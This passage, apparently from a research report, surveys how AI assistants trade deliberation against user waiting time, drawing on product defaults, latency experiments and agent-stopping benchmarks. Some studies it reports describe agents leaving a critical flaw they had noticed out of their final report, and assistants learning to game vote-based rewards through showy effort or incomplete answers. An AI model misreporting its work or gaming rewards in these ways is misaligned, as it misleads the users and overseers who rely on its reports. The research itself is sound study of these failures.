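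Besides what the provider's customer pays, Sun and colleagues counted the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. This raised the cost of the $1.24 software repair to $4.62, nearly three quarters of which was the user's time. The estimate assumes that the user can do nothing else while the model works. It leaves out the time that tools take to run, which would make the wait longer.

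The experiment mainly tested whether models could predict how hard a task was. The instructions mentioned that longer thinking takes time and costs money, but not how much either mattered to a particular user. A more promising approach is for the user to supply the deadline and the stakes, and for software to estimate the difficulty and set the effort.

### Anthropic's default for Claude Code

Most users never specify an effort level, so the default matters a lot. Two companies changed their defaults within a few months of each other and got opposite reactions.

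When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, and helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the program, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

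Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, the company reversed the change on April 7 and called it "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Later that month, the default effort was extra high for the newer Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

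A bug that Anthropic introduced on March 26 also makes the complaints harder to interpret. Until April 10, it repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model seem forgetful. Some complaints from the last twelve days before the reversal may have been about this bug, but it can't explain the earlier ones.

### OpenAI's router for ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it instead added a router to ChatGPT that sent some questions to a slower reasoning model. The launch went badly, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI soon restored an older model for some users and said it had fixed faulty routing. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded an AI sales company, told the magazine that routing feels "like magic" when it works and "broken" when it doesn't.

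On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. After that, a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, answered these users unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice".

WIRED spotted the change in the release notes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), adds figures that the release notes don't include. In four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. The summary concludes that users preferred speed to quality.

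OpenAI might have removed the router because of cost, whatever users wanted. Reasoning models are expensive to run, and free users don't pay for them. Cost wouldn't explain why fewer people used ChatGPT, but the router could have driven people away by sending questions to the wrong model rather than by making them wait. And daily use measures popularity, which can fall even while answers improve.

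The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better. That lesson might help someone choosing between medical treatments, but it makes less sense for someone asking which team has won the most Super Bowls, because longer thinking would hardly improve the answer.

OpenAI continued to shorten thinking times, reducing them for the Standard and Light settings on January 10, 2026, because it said users preferred faster responses. It also reduced them for the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore the previous level until February 4, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks. OpenAI also warns that thinking times aren't directly comparable between models, so a user who always picks the same setting may get a different amount of work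 after an update.

In September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching for its Plus and Pro subscribers as well. By the end of October, most paying users chose the level of thinking with a slider, while free and Go users could select Think for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business customers still had a setting that let ChatGPT think longer automatically.

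### What the two reactions show

The two reactions are compatible if the companies' users have different needs. Many free ChatGPT users want a simple answer and watch the screen until it arrives. Programmers often give Claude Code long tasks, where a mistake can take hours to fix, so they benefit more from extra effort. The wait is also less of a problem for them because they can do other work while Claude Code runs.

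This comparison is only suggestive, because the companies were responding to different signals. Anthropic acted on complaints, which come from people who care enough to write. The reported fall in ChatGPT's daily use came from people who left and may not have said why. Each group also includes people who would be better off with the other group's default, such as a programmer who wants to rename a file or a free user trying to understand a diagnosis.

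Most Claude Code users kept medium effort even after Anthropic drew attention to the setting. They may have preferred it, but they may also have ignored the notice, trusted Anthropic to choose well, or decided that changing the setting wasn't worth the trouble. They also didn't see what high effort would have produced, so they had little reason to suspect they were missing anything.

Suppose half of all users would be better off with high effort, but only 30% of them switch to it, while everyone else stays on medium, the default. Then 85% of users keep the default, but about 41% of those would be better off with high effort, so the 85% is weaker support for the default than it looks. A company could test for this by randomly starting some new users on medium and others on high. If most people in both groups stay where they started, keeping a setting is weak evidence that they prefer it.

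An active choice is better evidence of what users want. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to its health feature so that ChatGPT would normally use connected health data without asking each time. It said more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen this. But the default can still be wrong for the rest, and using medical records when someone doesn't want that may be much worse than asking an unnecessary question.

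The best default therefore depends on both the size of each group and how much its members stand to lose. Suppose 70% of laptop buyers lose $1 for each minute of delay and 30% lose $5. A ten-minute check leaves the first group $10 better off and the second $30 worse off. Most buyers would want the check, but if nobody changes the setting, checking by default costs buyers an average of $2 each.

An assistant can make the default matter less by giving an interim answer and then continuing to work. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add what it finds. A laptop assistant that did this could name A immediately, then begin its first check. The shopper at closing time could buy A and leave, while the one with a free weekend could wait, and neither would have to answer a question first.

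## Learning from interruptions, waiting and ratings

An assistant that doesn't ask a user how much deliberation she wants can still learn from what she does. She may stop a run early, wait for it to finish, ask a follow-up question or rate the answer. Observing these actions takes no extra time from her and shows how she acts during a real wait, which may differ from what she says about waiting in general. But a single action usually fits several preferences, so an assistant can easily misread it.

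### What a stop reveals

Suppose the laptop assistant reports 70% confidence in A and begins its first ten-minute check, and the user presses stop. She may value her time highly, say at $3 a minute, in which case the check would cost her $30 and is worth only $20. Or she may expect little from more work because she believes laptop reviews just repeat the manufacturer's claims. The check is then worth nothing to her, even if she loses only $1 a minute. Or she may already have what she needs, because she noticed in the first findings that B won't run her accounting software.

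A week later she is choosing between two phones, and the numbers are the same. If her time is worth $3 a minute, the assistant should recommend a phone at once. If she distrusts reviews, it should tell her that the check would use independent tests and let her decide whether to run it. If the accounting software settled her earlier choice, it should run the check, because the software has no bearing on phones. Economists call this an *identification problem*, which means that several explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which is right. The reported fall in ChatGPT use after the router arrived was ambiguous in the same way.

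The assistant can still learn something from the stop. Suppose it starts out thinking that a user is equally likely to lose $1 or $3 per minute of waiting. Users who lose $3 always stop the check, and 40% of those who lose $1 stop it for one of the other reasons. Out of a hundred users, 50 then stop because they lose $3 a minute and 20 stop for another reason, so a stop raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 71%. An assistant that ignored the other reasons would be certain of the higher rate after every stop, and would be wrong about 29% of the users who stopped it.

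Even if a user were perfectly rational and knew everything the assistant knows, her decision to stop a run would only put a lower limit on the value of her time. Stopping before the first check would show that her time is worth more than about $2.40 a minute, but not whether it is worth $2.50 or $25. Letting the run finish reveals even less, because she may be patient or may have gone to lunch. If the run ends after ten minutes, the assistant also doesn't learn whether she would have waited forty.

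Watching her stop the check repeatedly helps only if the circumstances change. Someone who always distrusts reviews will keep stopping it, and will look more and more like someone in a hurry. Higher stakes would let the assistant tell the two apart. If the better machine were worth $2,000 more than the other, the check would be worth $200, so a user who loses $3 a minute would wait for it, while one who thinks the check is worthless would still stop it.

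Asking a quick question when the user stops the assistant may cost her less than waiting for such a case. The assistant could offer three buttons: "Too slow", "Not useful" and "Got what I need". Choosing one takes perhaps five seconds, which costs the user about 20 cents on average. If her rate stays the same, knowing that rate would be worth nearly $3 on the phone purchase alone, because the assistant would otherwise skip a check that benefits 29% of users in her position.

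### Inferring how much someone thought

Inferring people's goals from imperfect decisions raises a related problem. Suppose someone picks the third laptop on a list of ten, although the eighth has the longest battery life. She may not care much about battery life, or she may care a lot but have stopped reading before the eighth. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) proposes a way to estimate the goal and the amount of thinking together. The paper calls the amount of thinking a "latent" budget because nobody observes it directly.

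The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, which treats poor decisions as random errors. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(b × value), where a larger b means the person picks the better option more consistently. The formula includes how good each option is but not how hard it is to find. If a shopper finds the best laptop on a short list and misses it on a long one, the model can't explain the difference, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that her tastes have changed.

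To build a latent inference budget model, the researcher first chooses a procedure that could describe how people decide, such as reading down a list and remembering the best laptop so far. The model then assumes that for each decision, the person draws a budget β, a number of steps, from a distribution that is typical of her or her group. She follows the procedure for β steps and acts on the result. Since the researcher can't see β, the model adds up the possibilities:

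P(choice) = Σ P(β | person) × P(choice | goal, β), summed over the possible budgets β

A computer then searches for the goals and budget distributions that make the observed choices most probable.

In the example, suppose the third laptop has the longest battery life of the first seven. Someone who cares only about battery life will pick it with any budget from three to seven laptops, and will pick the eighth with a larger budget. If every budget from one to ten was equally likely beforehand, her choice of the third laptop rules out one, two, eight, nine and ten, and leaves the rest equally likely. Seeing her choose from other lists, with the best laptop in other positions, would narrow the range and test the assumption that she cares only about battery life. If she regularly picked the lightest laptop wherever it appeared, a short budget would no longer be a good explanation for her choices.

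Repeating the calculation for every possible budget can be fast when the procedure has a usable answer after every step, as with the methods Dean and Boddy recommended for tasks with deadlines. A program that simulates ten steps of such a procedure has already produced the answers for budgets of one to nine steps, so it can consider all ten budgets in about the time it needs for the largest.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes. It inferred how many moves ahead the agents planned almost perfectly, and correctly predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This was an easy test, because the agents planned using exactly the procedure that the method assumed.

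Human chess was a harder test. From about 75,000 moves, the method inferred larger budgets for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games with more time per move, as expected if it measures thinking. But it predicted about 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8% predicted by an existing method that adjusts a different part of the search. In a third task, people described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three. The inferred budgets again made sense, since speakers seemed to consider how their partner would interpret them only in the hardest rounds, but inferring budgets did little or nothing to improve prediction accuracy. The evidence therefore supports using these models to measure how much people think more than to predict what they will do.

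### From thinking to waiting

These budgets describe a person's own thinking, which is different from her patience with an assistant. To estimate patience, a researcher would have to redefine the budget as the time the person lets the assistant work. The observed choice would be when she stops it or accepts its answer. The researcher would also need a log of whether she was watching and what she had seen by then, because an interim result that names laptop A gives her a reason to stop.

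A user's time budget also doesn't show why she has that limit. A user who usually allows ten minutes may be busy, or she may think the assistant achieves nothing useful after that. To separate these explanations, the researcher needs waits and stakes that vary for reasons unrelated to the user, ideally at random. If the assistant takes longer only on hard questions, the researcher can't distinguish the user's feelings about waiting from her feelings about hard questions.

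Another obstacle is that a user may provide few decisions to learn from. A chess player makes dozens of moves in a game, while a laptop buyer may make one purchase in five years. Researchers can pool similar people, as Jacob and colleagues did with chess players of similar strength, but then the model would treat a shopper at closing time as having average patience. The method does assign a new budget to each decision, so it can represent someone who is rushed on Friday and free on Saturday. The assistant would still need a clue, such as a mention of the closing time, to know whether the user was rushed.

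### Why people interrupt Claude Code

Users may interrupt an AI assistant for reasons other than impatience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from February 2026, experienced users interrupted more often than newcomers. Newcomers mostly approve each action before it happens, so they can reject an unwanted step without interrupting. Experienced users more often let the agent run, so they have to interrupt it to object. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

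Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% were due to slow, hanging or excessive work. In 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the code. In another 7% they already had enough help, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. An assistant that treated every interruption as a request for less work would misread at least the 37% that involved missing context, corrections or new requirements.

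Even the interruptions in this 17% reflect several preferences. A user may find the agent slow because her time is valuable, or excessive because she expects little benefit from the extra work. Experienced users interrupt around 9% of turns, so if the same share applies to them, these interruptions affect only about 1.5% of their turns.

Claude inferred these reasons from the session around each interruption, and the researchers then merged and edited some of the resulting groups. This inference probably works well when a user types a correction. It can't work as well when she stops the agent and leaves without explaining why, because the record looks the same whether she had to catch a train or lost faith in the agent.

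Changes in the agent also affect how often people step in. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent gives people fewer reasons to intervene, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the staff became more patient. Claude Code can also prevent interruptions by asking first. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

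### When one report is already finished

The results a user already has affect whether she stops a run. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people upload a dataset and a question, and two agents analyse the data separately. Users then vote for one of the two reports without knowing which model produced which. An analysis took 12 minutes on average. When one agent finished first, users sometimes stopped the other, and 80.6% of these stops came within ten minutes.

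The figure covers only people who stopped a run when one agent had finished its report and the other hadn't, so it doesn't show that four in five people lose patience within ten minutes. A second report was less useful to them because they already had one. Similarly, after one check in favour of A, another check by itself is worth nothing to the laptop user.

In DSArena, by contrast, the analysis that took longer won 69.3% of 2,038 votes from 779 users. Running time still mattered after the researchers accounted for the model and eight other features of the work, such as the number of figures. Without those controls, the result might only reflect better models running for longer and producing more figures and tables. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two running times multiplied the odds of winning by 1.59. Of the 1,751 votes with reasons, 60.9% mentioned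 completeness and only 11.1% mentioned speed.

DSArena's users tended to prefer the longer analysis once it was finished, yet some stopped long analyses early. These findings are compatible because users vote after the wait is over, when a longer report only takes more time to read. The least patient users may also be missing from the votes, since users must wait for both analyses to finish before comparing them.

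### Does waiting make an answer look better?

The DSArena votes can't show whether people valued the extra time itself or what the agents did with it. A test of this would need answers of the same quality that arrive at different speeds.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word. Each person had the same delay for all three of their tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. The same model wrote the answers in every group, and the text appeared at the same speed once it started. On a seven-point scale, people with the two-second delay rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 at nine seconds and 6.11 at twenty. They also found the answers less useful than the nine-second group did (6.19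 against 6.44), while the twenty-second group's usefulness ratings didn't differ reliably from either group's.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% said the AI seemed to be thinking or processing, while 45% said the delay made little or no difference. A few were annoyed, and one person in the 20-second group wondered whether the internet connection had failed. The delay didn't detectably change how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied the answers. But they were being paid to do set tasks, so they couldn't easily leave.

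In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people who could leave whenever they liked. Their main source was compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and can vote for the better answer. In spring 2026, if a model had recently answered the same question, the site decided at random whether to get a new answer or replay a stored one. New answers streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them, taking a median of 4.3 seconds. Replays took a median of 0.3 seconds, so the whole text seemed to appear at once.

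Visitors preferred the streamed answers. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes other than ties in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when the site replayed it. Voters more often called the replayed version superficial or incorrect, although the text was identical. When they compared answers to the same question from the random draw, Chen and colleagues found that a replay lowered the chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

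Chen and colleagues tested whether voters rewarded the wait itself by comparing slower and faster streamed answers of the same length. They used delays that occurred when a model's provider was busy, which had little to do with the visitor or the question. In 324,029 conversations, the slower answers gained no detectable advantage. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

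Doubling the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around a minute or two. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of everyday conversations. Replies there were much faster, and most of the loss came when they were slightly slower than the very fastest. The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but the estimates based on congestion didn't detect it for the later ones. So people's tolerance for waiting seems to depend on what they are used to, and an assistant can't rely on one threshold for everyone.

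### Reconciling the two studies

Tan and colleagues found that a longer wait improved people's opinion of an answer, but Chen and colleagues found no such improvement. Tan and colleagues lengthened the silence before the first word, whereas in Chen and colleagues' study, congestion lengthened the total time until the last word, for answers that typically took about 20 seconds already. Tan and colleagues also found no further improvement when they increased the wait from 9 seconds to 20. The two findings could both hold if an answer looks careless when it starts almost immediately, but gains nothing from more time once it is visibly taking a while. This is only a plausible explanation, because neither study varied both parts of the wait.

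The replays don't settle the matter, because they removed both the wait and the gradual appearance of the text. People may have thought less work had gone into a replayed answer, or they may just have found a sudden block of text harder to follow. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by telling half the readers that software sets the pace independently of the model's work. If the penalty were smaller for those readers, that would suggest that readers had been judging effort.

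The difference in behaviour is easier to explain. Tan and colleagues' participants had to finish their tasks, so a delay was unlikely to make them leave, whereas compar:IA users could leave without effort.

A missing follow-up question is as ambiguous as a stop, because a visitor may leave after getting everything she needed. Server congestion removes some of this ambiguity, because a busy server doesn't make an answer more complete. If people leave more often when the server is busy, the wait is the likely cause. Answers did contain slightly less reasoning at busy times, which weakens this argument a little. A researcher would need this kind of unrelated variation in waiting time to estimate patience, but it doesn't show how much the unasked questions were worth to the visitors.

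### The labour illusion

The vote against replays resembles the *labour illusion*, people's tendency to value a service more when they can see work going into it. Buell and Norton (2011) demonstrated it in *The Labor Illusion* through five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. When the results were identical, people sometimes preferred a website that made them wait but showed its work over one that returned results immediately.

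According to Chen and colleagues' account of the experiments, people valued the service more when it showed its search, but not when it searched more sites. When the search was shown, they tended to value the service less as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds. An assistant that listed each review as it read it might therefore seem more valuable to the laptop user than one that read the same reviews without showing them. Such a display can be honest and useful, but a company could also use one to make people trust an answer more than they should.

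### What a model learns from ratings

Developers often use ratings to train assistants. They collect votes between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the assistant so its answers score highly. Sun, Huang and colleagues propose using DSArena's votes in this way. If voters give too much weight to visible effort and too little to waiting time, the assistant will learn to do the wrong amount of work.

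A vote between two answers records only which one is better, so it can't register a delay that affects both. Even when one answer takes much longer, the voter may judge it after the wait is over. For the laptop user who loses $1 a minute, the best stopping rule takes 16 minutes on average and leaves an expected loss of $21 from a wrong purchase. An assistant that continued until it was 99% sure would take about 54 minutes and reduce this loss to about $1.50. If she saw both finished reports side by side, she would have good reason to vote for the second, even though the longer search leaves her about $18 worse off once her time is included. Training on votes like hers would teach an assistant to make checks she would rather it skipped.

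Long before chatbots, users' ratings failed to reflect how waiting affected them. In *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone describe an experiment they ran at Google in 2007. Forty people used two search engines, one that showed results in a quarter of a second and one that took between two and five seconds. Their ratings had no reliable connection with the delay. But when they could choose an engine for each search, people whose slow engine took four or five seconds picked the fast one more often. At five seconds, the delay roughly quadrupled the odds of choosing the fast engine. Only eight people tested each of the two longest delays, and the four-second result depended on three of them, so the exact figures are unreliable. The direction of the effect matches the much larger study by Chen and colleagues, in which waiting changed what people did but not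 how they voted.

Visible effort can also win votes at the expense of accuracy. In 37 of DSArena's comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report only 40.5% of the time. The sample is small, and the AI judges decided what counted as correct, but an assistant trained on votes like these could learn to spend extra time on charts when it should be checking its statistics. A user who can't check the statistics herself would notice only the extra effort.

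Using AI judges in place of users might improve accuracy, since the three judges chose the more correct report between 68% and 78% of the time, but it would make the problem with waiting worse. In a sample of 500 DSArena comparisons, users preferred the faster analysis 37.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the AI judges. The judges also preferred analyses with more tool calls more strongly than users did. An AI judge loses nothing while an agent works, so its preferences can't reflect what users lose by waiting.

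Developers could train on behaviour instead, but its ambiguity would cause problems. If they rewarded follow-up questions, an assistant could do well by leaving its answers incomplete. If they penalised interruptions, it could learn to finish before anyone had time to interrupt, even when users wanted it to keep going.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both how people vote and how often they continue a conversation. For long investigations, developers could also ask voters about the wait. The laptop user might vote for the 99% report but say that it wasn't worth another 38 minutes.

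## Getting the assistant to stop where it should

An assistant may know exactly how much deliberation a user wants and still not deliver it. It also has to notice when it has met the user's condition, and then stop. Current agents often stop too early, continue when more work no longer helps, misjudge how much of the budget a task will need, or ignore how much time has passed.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent stopping too early or continuing too long as a failure of control, separate from failures of reasoning. The distinction is useful because an agent can judge its evidence correctly at every step and still stop in the wrong place.

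### Stopping too early

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents answer before they have enough evidence. Their benchmark, SeekBench, consists of 190 runs in which experts labelled whether the evidence at each step was clear and whether it was sufficient. The researchers then had a model apply the same labels to 28,493 runs on questions that require searching. They compared a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with four search agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results.

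The untrained model answered without having seen clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of its runs, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. But the opposite error, giving no answer despite good evidence, rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered on good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence. Hard questions probably explain part of that difference, since they lead to both poor evidence and wrong answers. The models are also small and now old.

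Newer agents make a similar mistake on longer tasks. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) tested seven agents on updating the user documentation of software projects after a code change. In an audit of 1,267 of the agents' edits, 30.1% changed the first page that looked relevant and left other affected pages out of date. In 33.1%, the agent missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. A user who looks only at the edited page may see nothing wrong.

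An agent may stop even after it finds a good reason to continue. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs in which agents took a research project from first idea to written report. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In 54.9%, its search of the literature was thin. An AI judge labelled the runs. It agreed well overall with human experts on 50 of them, but Fei and colleagues consider the labels for this kind of failure less certain than the rest.

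In one run, an agent had to solve six physics problems, and its final score was the average of the six. It correctly noted that one very bad score, −12.1, was dragging down the average, but it gave up on that problem too early. After a single failed attempt, it spent its remaining effort raising another score from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by only about 0.07.

### Continuing when more work no longer helps

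Huang and colleagues showed that reasoning models often keep writing after they have found the answer. These models also tend to persist with problems they are failing to solve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compared people with six reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed attempts ran longer than their successful ones. The evidence on the models is weaker because each one tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is partly between models that are good at a puzzle and models that aren't.

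One possible explanation is that agents can't tell when their work has become useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested this with seven agents. Each question required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs, and the agent had eight actions to search and answer. In some runs, the search tool failed without warning and returned unrelated paragraphs. The researchers asked the agent about each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking couldn't affect what it did next.

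The agents called the failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions, which left the user with no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgments in a row on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

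The agents may have been right to try again after one useless result, because in some runs the tool recovered after one, two or three failures. But an agent that takes its own judgments into account should become more likely to stop as useless results accumulate. Without help, none of the four openly available models the researchers studied most closely did so.

### Misjudging the remaining budget

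A user who sets a budget needs the agent to predict whether the task will fit within it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent doing a task, then replayed the recording up to each turn and asked the same model how much more the task would require. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

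In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that would eventually fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings of failure came in the last fifth of the run, when stopping could save little of the budget.

Being good at a task didn't guarantee good estimates of its cost. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its estimated ranges contained the true cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true cost.

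Optimistic time estimates distort the user's decision about when to stop. The laptop user who loses $1 a minute should let the assistant run a check worth $20 to her if it takes ten minutes. If the assistant promises ten minutes and takes 25, she loses $5 by agreeing, and she would have declined if the estimate had been accurate.

### Ignoring elapsed time

A language model has no clock of its own, so it can't detect how long a user took to reply unless the software around it supplies the time. If a user asks for a laptop's price again after ten seconds, the assistant should just repeat its answer, but after a week it should look the price up again.

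Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built conversations like this in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published specifications, and varied how much time passed before the last question. At least five people judged whether the assistant should use a tool or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and compared them with the choices of 18 models. They gave equal weight to cases where people preferred a tool and cases where they preferred a direct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

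The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models used tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted a fresh look. They also used tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they treated the number of turns as a sign of how old the information was. Part of the problem was that models often overlooked the timestamps, which appeared in fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Qwen3 models although every message had one.

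These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment tested whether they repeated a search, not whether they met a deadline. Still, a model that fails to use the time printed on each message seems unlikely to detect on its own that a user's ten minutes are up.

### Telling the agent more

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what it seems not to know. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested several versions of this. In one, agents were told how many actions they had, shown a countdown, and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The three smaller open models then answered more questions, but when the source was failing, they gave most of their answers at the last possible action.

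When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, these agents answered at the sixteenth. They made roughly twice as many tool calls but got no more answers right. A user who says "at most an hour" is setting a limit, but an agent like this would use the whole hour.

Other instructions made agents stop earlier but for the wrong reasons. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer from memory, it often gave up on sources that were about to recover. Letting the larger Qwen3-32B reason first had a similar effect. The model answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, but when the source would have recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing any real result 47% of the time. Two of the four open models partly followed a stopping rule written into the prompt. Even showing the smaller models a running count of useless results at every step didn't make them use it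 to decide when to stop.

Reminders about time worked no better. Cheng and colleagues told models that the environment might change and that they should be aware of elapsed time, but this had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples considerably improved two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most other models.

### Training the agent to stop

Training can teach an agent to stop for the wrong reason. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked enough questions to make a diagnosis. A model trained by the obvious method, on examples of when to stop and when to continue, learned to stop when the conversation was long, whatever the patient had said.

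CaRT avoids this by training on pairs of nearly identical conversations. The one labeled "stop" ends with a question whose answer raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. The one labeled "continue" has a less useful question in its place, and the chance of a correct diagnosis is below 30%. Both conversations have the same number of questions, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. Each example includes a written reason for the decision.

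After this training, the model tended to stop just when the diagnosis became much more reliable, and it did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training hadn't covered, but the model trained with the obvious method did worse on these than stopping after a fixed number of questions. The written reasons improved the stopping decisions overall, but on a direct test of whether 102 conversations contained enough information, the model trained without reasons was right 85% of the time and the full version 66%.

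Lin and colleagues found that some parts of budgeting are easier to teach than others. On the box-pushing puzzle, training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated ranges for resource use improved less, containing the true amount 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model either declared every task impossible or produced unusable output. The skill also transferred poorly to a task the models hadn't trained on, where they kept only 17% to 36% of the score that training had given them.

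Training on people's preferences helped much more than including elapsed time in prompts. Cheng and colleagues report large gains on scenarios they had held back from training, though only for models with at most 8 billion parameters.

An agent trained to find answers doesn't automatically learn when to stop looking. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* also tested Search-R1, one of the trained agents that Shao and colleagues tested. When the source failed, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. At any given step, it was no more likely to stop after a long run of failures than after a short one.

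### Enforcing the rule from outside

The software around a model can also apply the stopping rule itself. In the same experiment, the agent judged each result, but after five useless results in a row, the software removed every action except answering. The table shows the percentage of questions each open model answered correctly, averaged over six conditions in which the source worked, failed throughout, recovered or broke down partway.

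| Model | No help | Told the budget | Rule enforced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 57.8 |

Telling the agent its budget led to about as many correct answers as enforcing the rule, and more for Qwen2.5-7B. But enforcing the rule saved searches. When the budget doubled, the rule stopped agents at the same point as before, while agents that only knew their budget used up the extra actions. A user who pays or waits for each search would notice the difference even if the answers were equally good.

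The rule also raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without help, improved from 40% to 51% when the source failed throughout. Its gain across all six conditions was too small to be reliable with 100 questions.

Enforcing the rule prevented few successes when the source recovered within three failures, which is how the researchers had set up the test. If a source recovers later, the rule can stop the agent just before the useful result arrives, so the threshold of five might be wrong for a real search engine. The rule also depends on the agent's judgment. When the failed results were on the right topic but lacked the answer, some models called them useless only 76% of the time.

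Lin and colleagues tested a rule that ends a run as soon as the agent declares the task impossible. It would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They calculated these savings by replaying recorded runs and apparently didn't count the tokens needed to ask the agent for an estimate at every turn.

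Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the user values a finished task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 40 of them fail, and each failed run costs $5. If the rule halves the $200 spent on failed runs but loses three successes, the user saves $100, or about $33 for each lost success. She should want the rule only if a finished task is worth less than that to her.

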